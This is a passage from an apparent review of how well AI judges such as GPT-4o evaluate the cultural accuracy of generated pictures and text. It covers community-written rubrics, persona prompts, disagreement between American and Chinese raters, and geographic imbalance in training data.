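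A judge can also reject good pictures because it applies a single criterion badly. The Pallanguzhi rubric requires cowrie shells or tamarind seeds as playing pieces. The researcher found these in nine pictures, and the same nine met every other criterion. In those pictures, GPT-4o accepted the pieces only 27% of the time and approved the whole picture 22% of the time. Rewording that criterion might therefore lead GPT-4o to approve most of the good pictures. The braille notetaker needs the opposite fix, since GPT-4o approved too many pictures of it.

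### When a model writes the rubric

Workshops take time, so many developers have a model write the criteria. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most important visual features of each object. GPT-4o's rubric for a notetaker required a screen or other visual display, which is of no use to a blind person. The community's rubric rules out devices that look like laptops or calculators with screens. GPT-4o's version could therefore reject a correct notetaker and accept a picture that participants would find misleading.

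The other rubrics had smaller faults:

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Requires a red band near the bottom | Red tape often signals that the user is deafblind |
| Mridangam | Omits the black circular membrane on the drumheads | The membrane is essential to the drum's tone |
| Chundan Vallam | Asks for decorations such as colorful flags | The bow should be plain wood |
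| Pallanguzhi | Requires exactly seven pits per row | The number can vary from five to seven |
| Kasavu saree | Allows cotton or silk | It must be cotton |

The saree rubric was otherwise close to the community's. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing such drafts to community members as a quick check, and holding full workshops when a draft is badly wrong. They compared the rubrics only by reading them, so the study does not show how much worse GPT-4o would have judged the pictures with its own criteria.

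Some evidence also favors model-written criteria. Most of the gain from FAITH, the metric by Malakouti and colleagues, comes from lists of expected elements that models wrote. Those lists covered activities that the researchers had found in Wikipedia and the Cultural Atlas, and models have probably seen these activities described more often than braille notetakers. GPT-4o also checked the combined lists for mistakes, whereas Johnson and colleagues used a single draft.

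The scoring rules differ too. Malakouti and colleagues score the share of expected elements that appear, so one false item lowers a good picture's score only slightly. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same item would make every correct picture fail. If each criterion independently had a 90% chance of being right, a rubric with six criteria would be entirely right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Model-written criteria are therefore safer in a graded score than in a pass-or-fail one.

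Even a perfectly informed model would lack a community's preference between accurate pictures. Notetakers commonly have either a standard keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, partly because this fits their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. The final rubric accepts either type of keyboard.

### Guidelines, definitions and examples

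A rubric written for one object doesn't help a judge assess another, so researchers have also tried more general guidance. Two tests of such guidance compared the same judge with and without it.

Nayak and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's VIEScore instructions with the guidelines they had written for their human raters, which included considering both the explicit and implicit content of the prompt. On their CulturalFrames images, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and local people's ratings of fit rose from 0.30 to 0.32. The average score for how well GPT-4o's explanations covered people's complaints rose from 2.19 to 2.37 out of 5.

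The gain in correlation was statistically significant, and Nayak and colleagues take it to mean that part of the gap comes from missing guidance. That part seems small, since a correlation of 0.32 is still well short of what a perfect judge could reach. GPT-4o was told in the guidelines that unstated elements matter, but not what they are, so for the Hindu wedding it still had to come up with the sacred fire on its own.

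*JuICE* also tested guidance by having Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, look for errors with and without definitions of the seven error types. Some versions of the prompt also contained 16 example paragraphs, two for each type of error and two with no errors. Another version also had 16 examples, but all the errors in them were thin (checkable).

| Guidance for Gemma 4 31B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
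|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Thin examples only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Examples of every type | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Definitions and examples of every type | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

The best version raised F1 by only 0.01, which is less than the variation between the four prompt wordings that the researchers averaged. This small gain reflects a trade-off between recall and precision. Judging by those two figures, Gemma marked about 30% more passages with full guidance, and roughly a quarter of the extra ones matched a reference error.

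With the guidance, Gemma's recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and by 4.5 points for thin ones, and not only because it marked more passages. With only thin examples, recall fell for four of the five types of thick error. Examples seem to direct a judge toward errors of the kind they contain, so a developer who collects only the easiest examples could make the judge worse at finding other kinds.

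The same pattern was clearer in stronger models. The table gives the average change across the three versions with definitions, examples of every type, or both.

| Change with guidance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| Precision | −0.042 | −0.039 |
| Recall, all errors | +0.049 | +0.052 |
| Recall, thick cultural errors | +0.122 | +0.104 |
| Recall, thin cultural errors | +0.096 | +0.054 |
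| Recall, thin linguistic errors | −0.017 | +0.016 |

F1 fell for both models, but the share of thick cultural errors they found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Each setting was run only once, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The gain is still large enough to matter for someone who wants the judge to catch such errors and has a person to remove false alarms. It also suggests that the unguided models could recognize more thick errors than they reported.

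Guidance did not help equally everywhere. With definitions and examples, Gemma's recall rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on English answers about Bangladesh, but it stayed at about 0.2 on American answers, which had the highest share of thick errors. *JuICE* treats definitions and examples as ways to draw out knowledge that a model already has, and questions whether they can make up for knowledge it lacks. That is a fair reading of its test, because the definitions are general. A definition of "connotation" does not mention that jasmine suggests funerals in Indonesia. A rubric can supply such facts, but someone has to write one for each object.

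Examples may add little when the task is already clear. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested how well AI judges decide whether answers to riddles from different communities are right. The judges' kappa with human raters was about 0.8, close to the kappa between the raters themselves. Adding ten examples to the prompt changed the judges' kappa with human raters by about 0.01 or less.

The question the judge answers may matter more than the examples. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated the same cultural question-answering items as three people. For how well an answer did its task, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective rubrics it was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people on the same rubric. The items, models and people were the same,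 so the difference comes from the question. Developers could raise agreement by asking only the more objective question, but then they would no longer measure what the other two rubrics cover.

### Does clearer wording help?

After finding that two researchers read the same criteria differently, Johnson and colleagues suggested rewording a rubric until people agree on how to apply it. They expected this to help a model judge too. Using disagreement between models to find the rubric's unclear parts would take less human effort. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested that idea on material that was not specifically cultural.

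Five AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied each part of a rubric separately. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.07. Rewriting an equal number of other parts had little effect, so the judges had been interpreting the wording of the high-disagreement parts differently.

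The judges did not agree any more with human experts, though. Their rank correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and casual dialogues, Han and Kim found no clear improvement in either kind of agreement.

This procedure would probably work even less well when the judges share a cultural misconception. If all five judges assumed that a braille notetaker has a screen, they would not disagree, so nothing would prompt a rewrite. A developer who refines a cultural rubric therefore needs to check the result against local people's judgments, because growing agreement among models could mean that they are making the same mistake more consistently.

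### Reference photographs and retrieval

A photograph can show details that are hard to describe, such as how the straps run along a mridangam. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) gave a vision-language judge reference material showing the correct subject of each picture. On 100 pictures, the judge agreed with people 98% of the time on whether the subject was the right one, and 94.5% of the time on whether the picture met a rubric about its context. The test was not about culture, and it did not include the same judge without references. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pictures were correct.

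Recognizing a subject may be easier than judging whether an unfamiliar variation of it is acceptable. Someone who has seen one photograph of a Pallanguzhi board with seven pits per row might reject a good board with five. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier findings that crowdworkers without the relevant background often struggled with cultural judgments even when they had reference images. A model could have the same difficulty, because a photograph doesn't show which of its details matter.

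Retrieval lets a judge look up an object it might not recognize. In *CAIRe*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) built a metric that takes a picture and a list of cultures, which can be countries, religions or cities. It searches a database of 6 million entries for the 20 that most resemble the picture, and selects the one whose name fits best. A model then reads the Wikipedia text for that entry and scores the picture's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5.

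The researchers tested the metric on pictures of 68 rare items, where the task was to pick out the relevant cultures. Its F1 was 28 points higher than that of any method without retrieval, including asking the same vision-language models directly. This is strong evidence that looking things up helps with obscure objects. But the result may overstate the benefit for objects without a Wikipedia article, since the researchers included only items that have one. GPT-4o supplied the answer key, so this part of the test does not measure agreement with local people.

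For common subjects such as breakfasts and weddings, Yayavaram and colleagues compared the scores with ratings by people from ten countries. The correlation was 0.56 for generated pictures and 0.66 for real ones. But people rated how relevant a picture was to their culture, not whether it was accurate. A picture of a drum without its black membrane could still lead to the article on the mridangam and get a high score for Tamil Nadu.

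To judge correctness, the model would have to compare each detail of the picture with the text, and the text would have to mention that detail. Looking up claims one at a time worked badly in *JuICE*. Retrieval seems best suited to identifying an object. The judge then still needs criteria for what makes a picture of that object acceptable.

### What a rubric leaves out

The community rubrics describe objects on their own. A wedding or a family meal would need criteria for how people, objects and actions fit together, and these could differ by region and religion. Writing them for every scene would be a huge task. Johnson and colleagues needed 27 participants for six objects, and acknowledge that their method could not cover the thousands of communities whose cultures general-purpose models depict. Having people correct a model's draft would be quicker, but the researchers suspect that live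 discussion draws out preferences that a quick review would miss.

Writing a rubric also means taking a position on questions the community has not settled. The British participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric. They acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria risks reproducing the dominant view within a community. The omission also favors the participants who accepted the tape, because a picture of a cane with red tape can now pass.

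## Whose judgments does a judge reproduce when cultures disagree?

People in the United States tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Suppose five Chinese raters each give a picture of such a meal 5 out of 5, five American raters each give it 2, and a model judge gives it 3.5. The judge's score equals the average human rating but is 1.5 points away from every individual rating.

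The average also depends on whom the researchers recruited. With nine Chinese raters and one American, it would be (9 × 5 + 2) / 10 = 4.7, and the same judge's score would be 1.2 points too low. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the researchers say who the raters were.

A more capable judge does not necessarily agree better with every group of raters. Narayanan had six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, judge the SummEval news summaries. The larger models generally agreed better with the experts, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

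### Pictures that divide American and Chinese raters

Lee and colleagues studied the problem for images with VOIR DIRE, a June 2026 benchmark. Its 626 items come in matched pairs, one with an American subject and one with a mainland Chinese subject, such as a celebratory meal in each country. They cover food and drink (294 items), architecture and symbols (204), and fashion and people (128).

Each item is a picture and a question that people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Three bicultural experts wrote the questions and dropped items that were unlikely to divide the two groups. They rejected a question about how appropriate a navy suit was for a law firm because the answer is the same in both countries. They also rejected one about how good a cup of instant noodles looked because the two groups' pilot ratings were similar.

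Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored the final items. They agreed well within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to −0.04) and differed by an average of 1.77 points. The difference was largest for Chinese food, at 2.89 points.

When placing each picture on a scale from Chinese to American, both groups put the American subjects near one end and the Chinese subjects near the other, but they disagreed about how good or appropriate those subjects were.

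Much of this disagreement comes from each group preferring its own culture's pictures. American raters scored the American pictures an average of 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than the American ones. Within narrower sets of items, the two groups' ratings had a weak positive correlation, at 0.04 to 0.39, so the groups agreed slightly more when comparing similar pictures than the overall figure suggests.

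The same preference helps explain why the alphas are much higher than the 0.32 that Nayak and colleagues found for ten countries. If five people all score one half of the pictures high and the other half low, their alpha will be high even if they disagree about which pictures are best within each half.

### High scores match the more generous group

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues had six judges rate the items: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash. They gave each judge ten versions of the prompt, for a total of 37,560 ratings. The table shows the mean absolute error, in points, against each group of raters.

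| Pictures | Error against American raters | Error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese raters. But they were also closer to those of whichever group came from the culture in the picture, which is what someone checking cultural authenticity would want.

This result is less encouraging than it looks, because each group tended to rate its own culture's pictures generously, while the judges rated nearly everything generously. The judges scored the American pictures only 0.16 points higher than the Chinese ones. American raters gave 213 items a score of 2 or lower, but only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings of those items were that low, depending on the model.

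This score compression can look like a cultural preference. Suppose one group gives a picture 2 and another gives it 4, while a judge with no cultural preference picks 3, 4 or 5 at random. The judge's score is on average (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67 points, from the second group's and (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 points from the first group's. The judge therefore appears to share the taste of whichever group gives higher scores.

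In VOIR DIRE, the Chinese raters were more generous than the American raters on most of the contested items. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the judges' lean therefore depends on how they sampled the items. If they had chosen more subjects that Americans like and Chinese people dislike, the same judges might have appeared to favor American views.

As a small check, Lee and colleagues collected 30 pairs of real photographs of subjects already in the benchmark. Chinese and American raters disagreed about these nearly as much as about the generated versions. On the study's measure of tilt, the judges leaned toward the Chinese raters by 0.18 on Chinese subjects and toward the American raters by 0.39 on American subjects. On average across both halves, they leaned slightly toward the American raters. The check supports the finding that the groups disagree, but not that the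 judges generally favor Chinese judgments.

AI judges also compress their ratings on questions that aren't about culture. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies of text evaluation in which judges avoided extreme ratings. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. If two groups of teachers disagreed about a strong essay, judges like these would probably score it closer to the stricter group.

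### What persona prompts and examples change

A persona prompt instructs a judge to answer as a member of a named group would. Lee and colleagues used American and Chinese personas, in English and in Chinese. The basic version described a typical person from the country, and the detailed one added an age range and the social media the person used.

The persona's nationality mattered most. When it matched the culture in the picture, the judges' error against raters from that culture was 0.81 points, versus 1.09 when it did not. Changing the prompt's language moved the correlations by less than 0.06, and adding detail to the persona had almost no effect.

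Lee and colleagues used a tilt score to measure how far the personas moved the judges. The score is −1 when a judge matches the Chinese raters and +1 when it matches the American ones. If the Chinese raters gave a picture a 4 and the American raters gave it a 2, a judge with a tilt of −0.35 would give it 3.35. On the Chinese pictures, the average tilt was −0.35 across all ten prompts and −0.20 with American personas. Llama 4 Scout was the only judge to end up closer to the American side, at +0.13.

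Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges seldom use the low end of the scale and, as a separate failure, lean toward one culture's norms even after a persona has partly corrected the first problem. The evidence for the second failure is weaker because the persona corrected so little of the first. Even with the most effective American persona, judges gave low scores to only 22% to 27% of the items that American raters had scored low. The judges' continued underuse of low scores could account for much of the remaining lean.

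Correlations offer some support for a separate lean. Every judge's average correlation with the Chinese raters was higher than with the American ones, and shrinking a judge's scale evenly would not change a correlation. But a judge that gives 3 to both mediocre and terrible pictures shrinks the scale unevenly, losing information at the low end, which the American raters often used for the Chinese pictures. A better test would be to adjust each judge's scores so that it used every rating as often as people did, then measure the lean again.

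Even with the best choice of judge and prompt for each combination, one large error remained.

| Pictures | Raters | Lowest error of any judge | Difference between the two groups of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| American | Chinese | 0.96 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.68 | 2.16 |
| Chinese | American | 1.26 | 2.16 |

The error of 1.26 came from Claude Opus 4.7 with an American persona and a prompt in Chinese. These errors would probably be somewhat larger on new pictures, because they are the lowest from many combinations tried on the same pictures.

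In May 2026, Lee and colleagues also tried giving the judge example ratings. Before rating a new picture, the judge saw five others with human scores, one at each level from 1 to 5. The scores came from either American or Chinese raters, and the pictures showed either American or Chinese subjects.

None of the four combinations made the judges give low scores more often. On the Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The tilt moved further toward the Chinese raters, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. With American personas, the examples moved the tilt from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37, undoing much of the personas' effect. It made almost no difference whose ratings the judge saw.

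Examples from American raters increased the judges' error against those raters by only 0.04 to 0.09 points, but it is surprising that they did not reduce it. One possible reason is that a score of 1 does not show what the rater disliked about the picture. Five examples may also be too few to convey a whole group's taste.

The sample of human raters is narrow too. The researchers recruited the ten young raters through social media groups connected to universities. The raters were also familiar with both cultures, which probably made the two groups' ratings more similar than those of typical Americans and Chinese would be. Five such people per group can show that a judge may fit one group better than the other, but not how most people in either country would rate the pictures.

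In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) had five raters in each of 12 countries read short chatbot conversations and decide whether the chatbot showed problems such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The most common answer was the same in every country on only one of 11 questions. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted the conversations to each country, so some of the differences may come from the texts.

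Ayad and colleagues also found that four judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. A judge's low agreement with people in a country may therefore partly reflect disagreement among those people.

### Age, gender and ethnicity

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) examined such disagreement among people in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 630 people rated how harmful they found roughly 1,000 generated images. The researchers balanced the raters across 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups.

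They also compared these ratings with those of experts trained in safety policy. For 25% of the images, most of the experts considered the image safe but the diverse raters considered it unsafe. The disagreement was greatest for images that might be biased. In an earlier study of chatbot conversations, experts were more likely than diverse raters to call content unsafe, so experts are not consistently more lenient.

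Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, released the ratings as a dataset called DIVE, with 637 raters and 1,000 images. The scale runs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Each group's average score is identical in the two papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
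| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Black raters gave the highest scores for harm to themselves and White raters the lowest, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. After adjusting for other factors, Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 57% chance that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. Age made almost no difference overall.

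Such gaps can still change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. The researchers had chosen images because they divided the policy experts, so typical images would probably produce fewer such disagreements.

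Combining categories such as age and ethnicity revealed more than using them separately. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members have a distinctive shared view. The ratio was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. But agreement within this younger group was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 among all raters, so knowing someone's age and ethnicity would not help much in predicting how they would rate a particular image.

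The categories were also broad. The "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians, and the "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East. Since all the raters lived in the US or the UK and spoke fluent English, the ratings do not show what people in India or China would think.

Rastogi and colleagues then tested whether a judge could reproduce the groups' ratings. They used a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.024 with no demographic information in the prompt, and 0.23 when the prompt asked the model to take a perspective such as that of an Asian woman over 44. Adding example ratings did not raise it further.

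The personas may not have caused this large improvement, because only the prompts with demographic information defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The other prompt gave the same range without defining either end, so the model may have used the scale inconsistently or even backwards. The improvement was also similar for every group, as it would be if the definition had caused it. A fair comparison would define the scale in both prompts and check whether each persona matched its own group better than it matched the others.

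### Can a model predict how groups differ?

Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test with newer models in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They compared 17 vision-language models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 822 people who had rated photographs, some for pleasantness and others for emotional arousal. The models rated all 900 photographs four times, once without a persona and once each as a young, middle-aged and older adult.

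The main results concern pleasantness, where the differences between age groups were much clearer. Without a persona, the models predicted people's average pleasantness ratings with a median correlation of 0.89. Adding a persona changed the models' ratings, but mostly not in the ways that people's ratings differed by age. Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower average ratings when playing an older adult than when playing a young one.

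The researchers then asked whether the models could predict which photographs older and younger people would rate differently. In the human data, a photograph's overall pleasantness predicted most of its age difference, with a correlation of 0.90, so a model could appear to predict age differences just by recognizing pleasant pictures. After adjusting for pleasantness, the models' age differences correlated with people's at only −0.03 to 0.09. Because the human estimates contain errors, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.60.

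The mismatch was clearest for 54 photographs that people found pleasant but are marked as sensitive in the dataset. The older persona lowered the models' ratings of these photographs by 0.85 points on average on a seven-point scale, whereas older people rated them 0.44 points higher than younger people did. The models' age adjustments correlated with each other at 0.43, which suggests that they shared a stereotype of older adults. Only 41 of the raters were 60 or over, so the size of the human difference is uncertain, but the overall result held under ten ways of estimating the age differences.

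Ridoy and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Luna Pro real age differences for other photographs, as part of a more elaborate procedure with simulated raters. The model predicted the direction of the differences better, but the adjusted correlation on 600 new photographs was still 0.11.

These results are a reason for caution about the gains from personas in VOIR DIRE. An American persona could reduce the error against American raters by lowering the scores of all Chinese pictures, without predicting which ones Americans would like. That would help a developer who needs the right average score, but not one who wants to choose the best picture for an American audience.

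### One score, several scores or a model of each rater?

Researchers can report a judge's agreement with a divided group of people in three main ways. They can compare the judge's ratings with everyone's average, report agreement with each subgroup separately, or try to reproduce individual raters' judgments.

Averaging people's ratings is practical when a developer has to make one decision for all users, and it removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Model judges can also predict the average well. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average more strongly than the ratings of 29 of the 36 participants did. GPT-5 was about as accurate as the average rating of two randomly chosen people. For a group that broadly agrees, such a judge could save a lot of work.

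The average for a divided group may represent nobody, as in the convenience-store example. It can also make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in tests on software tasks. Researchers often single out the items on which people disagree, and find that a judge agrees with the pooled human rating better than people agree with each other. But selecting items this way automatically lowers human agreement, and the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. When He, Shan and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that person gained a similar advantage on disputed summaries of computer code.

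A comparison in VOIR DIRE has the same weakness. The best judge had a weighted kappa of 0.27 with the group it matched better, while the kappa between the two groups of people was below zero. But the researchers had selected items that would divide the groups, so this does not show that the judge understands either culture better than the other culture's raters do.

If a single number is necessary, He, Shan and colleagues propose a score that is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree more. The researchers recommend publishing it alongside separate results for items with high, partial and low agreement. This shows how much people disagree, but not whether they disagree along cultural lines.

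Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of why this matters. Nineteen people from five African communities rated illustrated AI-generated stories about living with diabetes, roughly 40 per community. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored the same stories from 0 to 100.

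| Community | Agreement among raters (ICC) | Judges' correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

Luo raters agreed among themselves about as well as AmaXhosa raters did, but the judges matched the Luo raters far better. Disagreement among the raters therefore cannot explain the difference. The judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high for Xichangana stories, while Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. These errors would partly cancel out in an average across communities.

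The Xichangana result may partly reflect language. Those stories were in Portuguese and set in Mozambique, but one rater objected that the grammar sounded Brazilian. Whatever the cause, scoring the judge separately on these stories shows that it is unreliable there.

Separate reporting requires choosing the groups, though, and DIVE shows that a category such as "Black raters" can hide a more distinctive subgroup. It also requires enough raters in each group. If the correlation between two raters is 0.24, similar to the overall agreement in DIVE, then by the Spearman-Brown formula an average needs about 13 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. For 30 groups, that would be 390 ratings per image, compared with about 32 in DIVE.

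A developer with separate scores still has to decide which group to follow. Lee and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank cultures by correctness. The choice has to depend on the purpose. Chinese raters are the natural reference group for a picture that should represent Chinese food faithfully, but a restaurant advertising to Americans may also need to know what Americans find appetizing.

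Modeling individual raters would avoid having to define groups. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on text. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments about which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or less harmful, with "neutral" as a third option. Some prompts gave the model judge up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, along with that annotator's spoken explanations.

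The best setup used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included explanations. It raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Averaged over all setups, accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points higher with examples from the person being predicted than with examples from someone else, so the model learned something about individuals. Explanations were the most useful addition. The examples in VOIR DIRE had none, which may be one reason they failed to help.

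The gains were still modest. Averaged over all setups, the method was not significantly better than always predicting each person's most frequent answer. When someone disagreed with the majority, it correctly predicted that person's choice 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The four models tested were older, so current models may do better.

The method also requires people to record their reasons, which took about five times as long as recording their clicks and reading behavior. He, Qi and colleagues warn that such records raise privacy concerns and that developers might replace real raters with simulated ones. That would be especially risky for people with unusual views, because the raters who disagreed with others most often were the hardest to predict.

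## Does the make-up of the training data explain the gap?

Johnson and colleagues, who had GPT-4o apply rubrics written with three communities, warn that a judge trained mostly on Western images may be bad at evaluating pictures of other cultures. There is good evidence for part of this idea. When researchers leave non-Western material out of a model's training data, the model gets worse at recognizing landmarks around the world and at working out where a photo comes from. But these researchers did not compare their models' scores with local people's, so the link to judging is still an inference.

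### What the hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis combines three claims: the web contains few images and texts from some cultures, most training captions are in English, and the filters developers use to clean the data remove more non-Western than Western material. Each would lead to somewhat different errors.

A judge trained on few images of an object should confuse it with more common objects. It might accept an ordinary hand drum as a mridangam. If the captions are mostly in English, the judge should do better on what English speakers write about a culture than on what only local people mention. Asking in the local language should then help only if the model has learned that language well. If filtering causes the gap, training the same model on unfiltered data should reduce its errors on non-Western pictures.

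All three claims are about what a model can recognize or associate with a scene. They could explain why a judge overlooks the missing fire in the picture of the Hindu wedding, but they don't so easily explain why judges rarely give low scores.

### Where the images come from

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) measured geographic imbalance in three public sets of web images with English captions. They searched the captions for 20 common things, such as houses, beaches and wedding dresses, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the country from any place names. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the thing mentioned. Of the captions with an identifiable location, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries. A country's share of these captions correlated with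 the size of its economy at 0.82.

More than half of the captions named no place, so these shares may not hold for the datasets as a whole. Basu and colleagues also left out food and festivals because these vary across cultures. Leaving them out makes countries easier to compare, but it excludes subjects on which a judge needs local knowledge.

Caption language strongly affects which places a dataset shows. Among Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so keeping only English captions reduces coverage of places as well as languages. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its images were less varied, showing mainly mountains, scenic views and bridges, so the number of images alone does not measure how well a dataset covers a country.

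Filtering the training data can add to the imbalance. A common filter uses CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, to discard images that do not match their captions well. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong (2024) found that such a filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than data related to other countries. CLIP's weaknesses can therefore affect the data used to train later models.

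Current judges may have learned from a different mix of data. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), many strong vision-language models get a second stage of training on smaller, curated datasets, which rebalances what they learned from the web. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the training data of the leading proprietary judges, so the public datasets are only a rough guide to it.

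### Training without the English-only filter

The clearest test of language filtering is an experiment at Google DeepMind by Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), described in *No Filter*. They trained versions of SigLIP, a model that matches images with texts much as CLIP does. One version learned only from images with English captions, another from images with captions in any language, and a third from the same worldwide images with all captions machine-translated into English. Every version processed 10 billion image-text pairs, and they trained each one three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

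| Test | English captions only | All captions, original language | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Recognizing household items from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Recognizing concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Identifying a photo's country from 25 examples per country | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
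| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Canada, while the model trained on worldwide data identified it correctly. The English-only filter also reduced accuracy most for poorer households. On household items, the English-only model was 32.5 percentage points more accurate for the richest homes than for the poorest, compared with 27.4 points for the model with translated captions.

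The translated version did better than the English-only version on all four tests of worldwide images, although both learned only from English text. The harm therefore came from discarding images whose captions were in other languages, not from using English captions. Translation also helped with recognition, probably because the test labels were in English.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that a model pretrained on English data does not catch up when it later trains on worldwide data, but in their landmark tests one nearly did. It switched to worldwide data for the last third of its training and reached 49.2%, compared with 49.5% for the model that used worldwide data throughout. It also lost the English-only model's advantage on ImageNet, so the final stage of training had a large effect on both results.

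### Does more data help?

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, extended this work to 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest previously reported dataset. They report that the extra data helped much more on tests of cultural diversity than on standard Western ones. They also tested a CLIP-based quality filter and increased the share of seven languages that are rare in the data, including Bengali, Hindi and Swahili.

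Their cultural average combines two skills, identifying where a photo comes from and recognizing what it shows. The table separates them, using averages calculated from the published results. Positive numbers mean more errors.

| Change in the training data | Western tests | Locating photos | Recognizing objects and landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs | about 0 | −3.6 points | −0.9 points |
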